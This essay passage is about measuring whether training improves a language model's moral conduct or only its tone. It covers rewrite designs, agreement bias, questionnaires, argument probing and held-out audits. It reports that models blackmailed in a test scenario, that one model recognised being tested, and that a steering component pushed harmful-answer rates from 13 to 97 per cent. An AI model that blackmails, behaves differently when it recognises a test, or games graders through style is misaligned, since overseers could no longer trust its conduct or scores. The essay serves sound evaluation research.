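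### Splitting a gain into tone and content

An evaluator can find out how much of a model's higher score comes from tone by filling in a two-by-two table, with the old and new models' answers each graded in a neutral and a warm tone. Suppose the old model writes neutrally and scores 6.0 out of 10, and after training the new model writes warmly and scores 7.2. The evaluator has the old answers rewritten warmly and the new ones rewritten neutrally, and the judge grades all four sets.

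| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Old content** | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| **New content** | 6.2 | 7.2 |

A warm tone raises the score by 1.0 with either content, and the new content raises it by 0.2 in either tone. So 1.0 of the apparent 1.2 gain comes from tone and 0.2 from content.

An improvement of 0.2 could reflect a large change in the advice if the judge responds only weakly to moral content. The evaluator can measure how strongly it responds by reversing the recommendation in a set of good answers. If that lowers the average score by 4 points, then 0.2 is about what one would expect if training had corrected 5 per cent of the recommendations. If it lowers the score by only half a point, 0.2 could mean that training corrected 40 per cent of them.

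Detecting a small difference also requires many dilemmas. Suppose the difference between new and old content varies from one dilemma to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 dilemmas, the standard error of the average difference is 2/√100 = 0.2, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. With 400 dilemmas, the standard error is 0.1, which is barely enough to distinguish a difference of 0.2 from zero.

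The calculation is more complicated if the effect of a warm tone on the score depends on the advice. Suppose the old content in a warm tone scores 6.3 instead of 7.0, and the other scores stay the same.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Old content** | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| **New content** | 6.2 | 7.2 |

Starting from the old model, an evaluator who changes the content first gets 0.2 for content and then 1.0 for tone. If she changes the tone first, she gets 0.3 for tone and then 0.9 for content. Both splits add up to 1.2 and neither contains a mistake. They differ because the new content and the warm tone together add 0.7 more than the sum of their separate effects:

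7.2 − 6.3 − 6.2 + 6.0 = 0.7

This extra amount is an *interaction*. It would arise, for instance, if the judge rewarded kindness in honest advice but hardly at all in dishonest advice.

The 0.2 is how much the new advice would have gained in the old tone, and the 0.9 is how much the warm model would lose if it went back to the old advice. Averaging the two splits gives 0.55 for content and 0.65 for tone, but the averages measure neither effect, so it is better to publish all four scores. An evaluator who skipped the warm version of the old answers would have found 0.2 for content and 1.0 for tone in both examples and missed the interaction.

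*RATE*, the method of rewriting an answer twice, separately estimates the effect of removing a feature from answers that have it and the effect of adding it to answers that lack it. Here, removing warmth from the new answers lowers the score by 1.0, while adding it to the old ones raises the score by 0.3. The researchers found that these two effects can differ substantially in real reward models.

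### Making the rewrites

A rewriting model has to produce two of the four sets of answers in the two-by-two table, and the rewriting itself can change a score. When GPT-4o rewrote film reviews for *RATE*, it also corrected typos that it had been told to leave alone. It is therefore safer to rewrite each answer twice, as *RATE* does, and fill all four cells with rewritten text. The side effects cancel only if they are similar in both directions and affect the score equally in both tones. A rewriter that adds a new reason whenever it adds warmth would break the first condition.

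The choice of rewriter can also affect the results. For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 scientific papers, which five models then reviewed. Each rewriter presented the evidence more emphatically in one version and less emphatically in another. Under standard reviewing instructions, the scores of the two versions differed by 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 had written them and by 0.30 when GPT-5.5 had. For some other features, scores rose on average whether the rewriters strengthened or weakened them. An evaluator who tested only one direction would have attributed the increase to the feature. A test of moral advice could have both problems, so it should use at least two rewriters and change tone in both directions.

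The model that rewrites the texts should not also judge them, because a judge may favour text that resembles its own output. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded their rewriting model from the judging. Chen and colleagues went further and used three unrelated model families to write, check and judge the edits.

People still have to confirm that the moral content has not changed. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered dilemmas and agreed that every one kept its central conflict. Of these dilemmas, 94 per cent passed all five of the reviewers' checks, and the problems they found included accidental changes of tone. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changed which features of a case stood out while holding the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes fixed. Someone rewriting moral advice also has to hold the reasons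 fixed. Reviewers should see the two versions in random order and answer separate questions about the recommendation, the reasons, the facts and how firm the advice is.

Firmness is the easiest of these to change by accident. "You might want to tell the buyer" is gentler than "Tell the buyer", but it also makes disclosure sound optional. Chen and colleagues originally planned to add hedges as a control, then realised that hedging changes the strength of a claim. A warm rewrite should therefore express sympathy without softening the instruction.

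The tone measure needs checking as well. Burnham found that, in all three models he tested, asking for emotional valence recovered human valence labels slightly better than asking for "sentiment". Even a careful instruction can mix valence with stance. In *RATE*, rewriting film reviews to have the opposite sentiment turned "the worst movie" into "the best movie". This changed the reviewer's opinion, and the equivalent edit to moral advice would reverse the verdict. A simple check is to have the tone measure rate warm and curt versions of both recommendations. Its ratings should vary with the tone but not with the recommendation.

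*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models report statistics, had a judge record changes of tone and changes of fact separately. The judge marked a change of tone only if the conclusion stayed essentially the same, so it would not mark one in an answer that became both more optimistic and wrong. A moral evaluation would be better if it rated tone whether or not the verdict changed.

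Length is hard to control. The warm reply that tells the seller to disclose the fault has 30 words, and the curt one has 10. Chen and colleagues kept most edits within 10 per cent of the original length, and Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, kept theirs within 15 words. But padding a curt reply can change its content. Chen and colleagues' rewriter lengthened sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim. In one batch of 46 such edits, most annotators said that 67 per cent had changed how far the claim went. Better instructions didn't solve this. A program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 11 per cent, but the annotators still disagreed so much about added detail that the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. Trimming the warm reply is probably safer than padding the curt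 one.

These checks discard a lot of material. Automatic checks rejected about a quarter of the edits in that study before anyone read them, and the annotators confirmed only 96 of the 190 controls. An evaluator who needs 400 good pairs may have to start with twice as many.

### Adjusting for tone with regression

Sometimes nobody can rewrite the answers, for example because an evaluator has only old scores and a tone rating for each answer. She can then fit a regression, as Arena did with its votes:

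score = a + b × version + c × warmth + error

Version is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The coefficient c estimates how much the outcome changes with each point of warmth, and b estimates the difference between the models at equal warmth. Interpreting b as the moral improvement can be badly wrong in three situations.

The first problem arises when the value change causes the new tone. Suppose training makes a model give more weight to the buyer's safety. The model then recommends disclosure more often, which raises its score by 0.5. It also begins to sound alarmed about dangerous faults, and the judge adds 0.6 for that. The value change raised the score by 1.1, but a regression that adjusts for alarm would estimate the effect at only 0.5. Tone is a *mediator* here, a step through which the value change affects the score, and removing its effect is *over-adjustment*.

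The regression would give the same result if the training examples had been written in an alarmed style and the model had copied it. Removing the 0.6 would then be correct. We can't tell the two cases apart from the scores, but a model that sounds just as alarmed about a scratched door has probably only picked up a style. Qiu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in scientific writing, where bold language may come from strong results or from the writer's preference for it. To separate the two, they held the results fixed and had a language model write each abstract in 30 different styles for comparison.

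Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce bias. Suppose the old model is warm only towards bereaved users, while the new one is warm towards everyone. Comparing equally warm answers then matches the old model's answers about bereavement with the new model's answers on all topics. If the judge scores answers about bereavement generously, the old model will look better than it is. Comparing the models' answers to the same questions removes this problem, but not similar ones caused by differences between the answers themselves.

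The second situation is a poor measure of tone. Let b be the true content effect and let the new model's extra warmth be worth w points of the score. Suppose that, within each model's answers, only a fraction λ of the variation in the warmth ratings reflects real warmth and the rest is random error. The regression then removes only λw of the tone effect and reports

b + (1 − λ)w

In the first two-by-two example, b was 0.2 and w was 1.0. With λ at 0.6, the regression would give a content effect of 0.6, three times the true figure. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the error is in the ratings. Averaging several people's ratings of each answer would raise λ. Systematic errors are worse, because they can bias the result in either direction. If the tone measure scores "tell the buyer" as colder than "you don't have to", adjusting for tone also adjusts for part of the verdict.

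In the third situation, the old and new answers don't overlap in warmth. Suppose the old answers have warmth ratings from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and the new ones have ratings from 5 to 7, with an average of 6. Among the old answers, each point of warmth adds 0.3 to the score. If that continues up to 6, the extra warmth adds 1.2 points and explains the whole gain from 6.0 to 7.2. If warmth stops helping at 4, it adds 0.6 and the new content accounts for the other 0.6. No old answer was warm enough to show which is right, so the result depends on how the evaluator assumed warmth affects the score above a rating of 3.

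The evaluator can see this problem by plotting the warmth ratings for both models. If the ranges overlap a little, she can compare the answers within the overlap, but her conclusion then covers only the new model's coolest answers and the old model's warmest. If the ranges don't overlap, she needs warm versions of the old answers or neutral versions of the new ones. She would learn more from even a few hundred checked rewrites than from a regression on thousands of answers with no overlap in warmth between the models.

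## Measuring choices, actions and reasons instead of impressions

Rewriting hundreds of answers in two tones takes a lot of checking. An evaluator can avoid much of that checking by asking the model for a single letter or number, or by giving it a task and recording what it does. The grader then sees no prose whose warmth could affect the score. But training that makes a model more agreeable can also change which letter it picks, so these measures need their own checks.

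### Verdicts without prose

The simplest measure is a *forced verdict*. The evaluator describes the slipping gearbox, asks "Should the seller tell the buyer?" and accepts only "yes" or "no". With many models she can also see the probability of each answer, so she would notice if the probability of "yes" rose from 60 to 75 per cent, even though the model answers "yes" both times. Ratings from 1 to 6 work similarly.

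A model that has only become more inclined to agree, for instance through steering along the valence-assent axis, will look more honest on this question. This tendency is usually called *agreement bias*. The usual check is a *reverse-worded item*, which states the opposite view, so that anyone who holds the value has to disagree.

Suppose a model favours disclosure in a share *h* of cases, and agreement bias adds *g* to its share of "yes" answers whatever the question. Then

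yes to "Should he tell the buyer?" = *h* + *g*

yes to "Is it all right to keep quiet?" = (1 − *h*) + *g*

In an invented example, training raises the model's rate of approval for telling the buyer from 70 to 85 per cent, and for keeping quiet from 30 to 45 per cent. These increases contradict each other because the two choices are opposites. Solving the equations gives *h* = 70 per cent both before and after training, while *g* rises from 0 to 15 points. An evaluator who asked only about telling the buyer would have reported a 15-point gain in honesty.

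The equations work only if the bias adds the same amount to both questions, which it can't do when one of the rates is close to 100 per cent. Reversing an item by describing the opposite act is also safer than inserting "not", because a model that overlooks the "not" will give both versions the same answer and wrongly look agreeable.

Offering two acts to choose from ("A: tell the buyer", "B: say nothing") removes the word "yes". The evaluator then has to swap the letters in half the cases, because some models favour a position, and balance how pleasant the options sound. The same two acts can be worded as "be open with the buyer" and "hide the fault", which makes disclosure more attractive, or as "put the sale at risk" and "protect the sale", which makes silence more attractive. If a model chooses disclosure from the first pair and silence from the second, its choice depends on the wording.

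### Choosing between traits

Single verdicts are weak evidence of a model's general character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to take on 11 personas. One was "loving", which validates feelings and offers kind support. Another was "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, so the researchers measured *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from behaviour.

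Researchers gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one for the conversation without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and a judge model identified the trait it had chosen. From 25,000 of these judgments, covering about 150 traits, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each trait. The "flourishing" and "loving" personas both moved Llama 3.1 8B away from traits like arrogance. "Flourishing" made the model emphasize ethics more and sycophancy less, while "loving" made it gentler and more contemplative.

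This measure doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but tone still affects it. The judge can go only by the manner of the reply, and many of the traits are themselves ways of speaking. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. In their main example, the caring, casual and protective versions of Llama all decline to help someone buy steroids.

A change of tone alone can look like a change of preference. Suppose a model chooses "candid" and "gentle" equally often both before and after warmth training, but after training half its candid replies sound gentle enough to mislead the judge. The judge will then name "gentle" 75 per cent of the time. If these were the only two traits, "gentle" would appear to lead by 191 Elo points, even though the model's choices had not changed. An evaluator can measure this error by telling the trained model to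 be candid and counting how often the judge still answers "gentle", then use that rate to correct the original results.

The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the examples used to train the personas, so it may have been detecting its own version of each trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges could introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and a second judge.

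They also ran TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, and scored it from the probabilities of fixed answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with "flourishing", the persona meant to tell hard truths, and to 47.4 with "loving". The changes were smaller in Llama and slightly positive in Gemma 3 4B. Both personas lowered Qwen's accuracy by about the same amount, so the likely cause is the training procedure rather than either character. Still, a stronger preference for ethical traits evidently did not consistently improve truthfulness.

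### What a questionnaire shows, and what it leaves out

A model answers a value questionnaire with numbers, so its writing style can't sway a grader. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence. They trained three small models to give the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, to every statement about one target value and to rate the other nine as before.

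On statements that the models had not seen in training, ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56. Comparing target and non-target values is a good check on tone, because a model that had only become less agreeable would have lowered all its ratings. Here, though, the training examples explicitly taught the models to leave the other values alone. The comparison would be more informative for an intervention not designed to be selective, such as fine-tuning on kind answers.

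Raising a value worked much less well. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room for increases on a six-point scale. This *ceiling effect* can hide a real improvement in a model that starts out well-behaved. The high starting ratings may be partly due to agreement bias, because the example statements all express approval of a value ("I am always eager to set high standards"). Testing the models on reverse-worded statements would show how much this bias raised the ratings.

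To test whether the new ratings affected moral judgments, Nie and colleagues used everyday dilemmas posted on Reddit. They measured each model's probabilities for three verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the poster is not in the wrong, or neutral. For each post, they had worked out which verdict someone who cared less about the target value should favour. Their measure adds the rise in that verdict's probability to the fall in the opposite verdict's, so a shift from the opposite verdict to neutral gets half credit. The average gain was 5.1 points in Falcon3 7B, 10.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 in Qwen3 8B. Because a point of probability that moves straight from the opposite verdict to the favoured one counts twice, Qwen's 18.5 could come from a shift of about 9 points.

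Conformity was the exception. The models rated it lower on the questionnaire, but the verdicts of all three moved slightly in the wrong direction. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules and holding back. When the researchers reworded them to describe active choices, the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Rewording benevolence statements from action to restraint weakened their effect on verdicts. Two sets of statements about the same value can therefore lead to different judgments, and a drop in questionnaire ratings would not predict the difference.

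The models' actions were even less predictable. In a set of text-based games, models trained to give less priority to achievement scored fewer points, as expected, and committed fewer ethical violations. Training them to give less priority to power reduced violations in two models and increased them in the third.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, measured the same intervention in several ways. They built two sets of steering vectors for the same ten values in Qwen2.5-7B, one from ordinary answers and the other from answers written under an instruction to hold the value. On a six-point questionnaire, the first set raised the target value's score by 1.86 points and the second by 2.44. When the model answered the same questions in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the gains were 1.03 and 1.12. As a share of each scale's range,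 the questionnaire gains were about four times as large (37 and 49 per cent, compared with 10 and 11). This may be partly because Han and colleagues had used questionnaire scores to decide where in the model to steer.

Vectors built from instructed answers also shared a component unrelated to any particular value. Adding it alone made models more obedient. On one benchmark, it raised the share of attempts that got harmful answers out of Llama-3.1-8B from 13 to 97 per cent. Some of what looks like benevolence on a questionnaire could therefore be a tendency to go along with whatever the prompt appears to call for. The vectors still affected conduct in the text-based games, where steering towards power increased violations and steering towards benevolence reduced them.

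Even an accurate rating of a value doesn't show how a model would apply it. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a utilitarian and a Kantian would both report caring about harm. They would still disagree about many cases, because the utilitarian adds up harm across everyone affected, while the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Kierans and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models were consistent within a moral questionnaire and within a set of concrete cases, but gave conflicting answers between the two.

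### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can choose disclosure under every wording without responding to anything that makes disclosure right. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes the distinction between moral performance and moral competence that Julia Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026. *Moral performance* is producing morally appropriate answers, whereas *moral competence* also depends on why the model produces them. The *facsimile problem* is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend tests designed to detect when a model is imitating moral reasoning.

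Part of moral competence is noticing what matters. Most test cases make this easy by leaving out irrelevant detail and using loaded words like "steal". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on standard cases with their answers on new ones that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided loaded language. Six models, all now old, identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons for them, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. Nearly 1,200 people, who did not need philosophical training, compared pairs of answers on each of these five tasks.

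Every model did at least as well as ordinary people on the standard cases, but three models did worse at picking out the relevant features in the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the human answer on that task fell from 53 to 41 per cent. The human answers were a high standard because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the five tasks.

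The raters were judging prose, and Kilov and colleagues accept that differences in style may have swayed them. But a constant advantage in style can't explain the drop, because it would have helped the models equally in both experiments. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the two experiments used different cases and drew their raters mostly from different countries. To reduce the influence of style, the evaluator could plant five relevant facts in each case and count how many of them the model lists, along with how many irrelevant ones.

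### Whether models are bad at moral reasoning

MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, comes close to such a count. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that the benchmark underrates the models. Seth Lazar also worked on *Discerning What Matters*.

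Zhu and Lazar first argue that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might consider, while the models had to write one coherent analysis, which leaves things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria too, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

Second, they argue that many criteria were too specific. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and proposed more general versions, which a second model reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

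Both results are good reason not to read a low score as poor moral reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of good reasoning. The lists written by Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, which suggests that many of the points are generic enough to appear in any long list. Comparing each list with the philosophers' points for a *different* dilemma would show how much of the coverage is generic. The reworded test also hardly distinguishes between models any more. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the rewording may have created a new ceiling.

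Zhu and Lazar limit the claim to structured dilemmas. They accept that a model could do well on these dilemmas and still fail in messier situations, and that their results don't show whether it reaches its judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### Elevated language and the choice beneath it

Moral vocabulary can impress a grader, as warmth can. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether to break a promise. Judge models sorted more than 600 responses into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through following society's rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6).

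The top two stages of moral reasoning accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20 per cent in people. About half of people reason mainly at stage 4, but only 10 per cent of the responses were at that stage. The stage hardly depended on the dilemma or on how the researchers asked. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the phrases of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies them.

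They then compared each model's reasoning with the action it chose. The two were fairly closely associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to argue from high principle and then choose an action more typical of stage 3 or 4. This gap between reasoning and action was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning.

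The evidence for this mismatch is suggestive at best. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and one action can follow from reasons at several stages. A person may refuse to steal because it is illegal or because of a principle about other people's rights, so calling the refusal a "stage 4 action" requires interpretation. The stages may also partly measure style, since models that wrote more complex sentences tended to be placed at higher stages. Kasat and colleagues also concede that the highest stages resemble what developers already train models to say.

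A more direct test would check whether the model's argument supports the option it picks. The evaluator could collect the model's choice as a letter, delete any verdict from its argument, and ask several readers which option the argument favours. If the model regularly chooses "say nothing" but argues that the buyer has a right to the facts, its reasons don't support its choice, however well it writes.

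### Questioning each step of an argument

Henselmans and colleagues tested models' reasons by challenging them. Nine recent models gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument each model used and wrote the critical questions that apply to that type. For example, if a model argued that the seller should disclose because honesty matters, a question might be whether some other value matters more here. The model answered, and two judges scored each answer on whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

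Most of the defences held up. Seven of the nine models failed at least one criterion in 1 to 13 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 did so in over half. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strongest version of the facsimile worry, in which an imitation fails as soon as someone questions its steps, is false for this set of dilemmas. The results don't rule out a weaker version, because a good enough imitation would include plausible answers to familiar objections.

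Manner can still affect the scores with this method, too. Defences that scored poorly for sufficiency were about as long as the others but used words like "might" and "could" about 50% more often. The judges may have been right to penalise these defences, since a model that qualifies every claim under pressure is no longer really defending its position. The judges may also have disliked the cautious style.

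In at least a fifth of dilemmas, each model whose reasoning was available also used one type of argument while working out its verdict and another when presenting it. Arguments from consequences were twice as common in the final answers as in the reasoning. An evaluator who read only the final answers would conclude that these models care more about consequences than their reasoning suggests.

### Recording what the model did

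Actions can be scored without anyone reading the model's prose. In Libert and colleagues' simulated tasks, a program checked the model's next message for one particular command, so the message's tone could not affect the score. In one task, the model provided technical support to a confused elderly customer and could recommend a more expensive plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2 per cent of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

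The same nine models were tested in this study and in the test of arguments, and doing well in one did not mean doing well in the other. GPT-5.4 defended its arguments best, failing only 1 per cent of the time, but had the lowest average score for acting coherently (0.53 out of 1). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest failure rate in the test of arguments but the third-highest score for its actions. The ranking could easily change because there were only three simulated tasks, but the contrast is a good reason to measure both arguments and actions.

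Counting actions moves the problem of wording from the grader to the scenario. The models' actions in these tasks depended heavily on phrasing, so an evaluator needs several versions of each task. A single action can also be hard to interpret. In a task about a financial company's data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave a customer the details, even after the company's lawyers warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. An evaluator who only counted disclosures would score this as admirable openness, despite the lawyers' warning.

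### Audits unlike the training

A developer who trains a model on situations resembling those in an audit can raise its score without changing much else. An audit is *held out* if the developer has not trained the model on it or on close copies of it, and has not used it to choose between versions of the model.

The best evidence that this matters comes from Anthropic. Earlier Claude models sometimes failed a blackmail test like the one used with the emotion vectors, and Claude Opus 4 failed it in up to 96 per cent of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training directly on cases like this test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

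According to the newsletter-style summary in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training examples of good behaviour reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent. When the same examples also included the model's ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 per cent. The test counts acts of blackmail, so thoughtful prose alone could not have lowered the rate.

Anthropic eventually chose training material that looked different from the test. Its post on the research, *Teaching Claude why*, describes examples in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advises them. The car seller is such a user. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios. Learning to advise other people well apparently changed what the model did when its own interests were at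 stake.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, so the test can no longer show which model is better. A perfect score can also mean that a model recognises the test, as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Held-out audits therefore have to be hard to recognise as well as unfamiliar. If a judge model grades audit transcripts for general good character, tone can affect the result again, so it is better to have the judge record specific acts.

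### The gearbox as four results

Suppose a developer has trained a model to give sellers better advice. She prepares 200 cases like the gearbox one, each with a different fault, and measures four things.

She measures the verdict with forced choices in balanced wording. To measure the reasons, she edits each case in two ways and asks for the choice again. In one edit the buyer has no legal right to sue, and in the other the buyer already knows about the fault and has accepted it. A model that gives weight to the buyer's need for the facts should still recommend disclosure after the first edit and usually stop recommending it after the second. The difference between how often it recommends disclosure in the two versions therefore measures its reasons without relying on what it says about them.

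To measure action, she gives the model a car's full service record, has it write and post the advert, and checks whether the advert mentions the fault. To measure tone, she has people rate the warmth of the model's written advice from 1 to 7. They rate only replies that recommend disclosure, so that they don't mistake welcome advice for warmth. The results below are invented.

| Result | What she measures | Before training | After training |
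|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Choices in favour of telling the buyer | 70% | 82% |
| Reasons | Rate when the buyer can't sue, minus rate when the buyer already knows | 66 − 30 = 36 points | 78 − 60 = 18 points |
| Action | Adverts that mention the fault | 55% | 54% |
| Tone | Average warmth of the advice | 3.1 | 5.6 |

The model recommends disclosure more often. Its warmer tone can't have misled a grader about this, because the choices contained no prose. But it now also recommends disclosure in 60 per cent of cases where the buyer already knows about the fault, twice as often as before. It seems to have learned to recommend disclosure with less regard for whether the buyer needs it. The adverts it writes are no more likely to mention the fault than they were before.

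If a judge model were asked which version was more ethical, it might well choose the new one because of its advice or its warmth. The developer can report that the new model recommends disclosure more often and sounds kinder, but she has no evidence yet that it would be more honest if it were selling the car itself.
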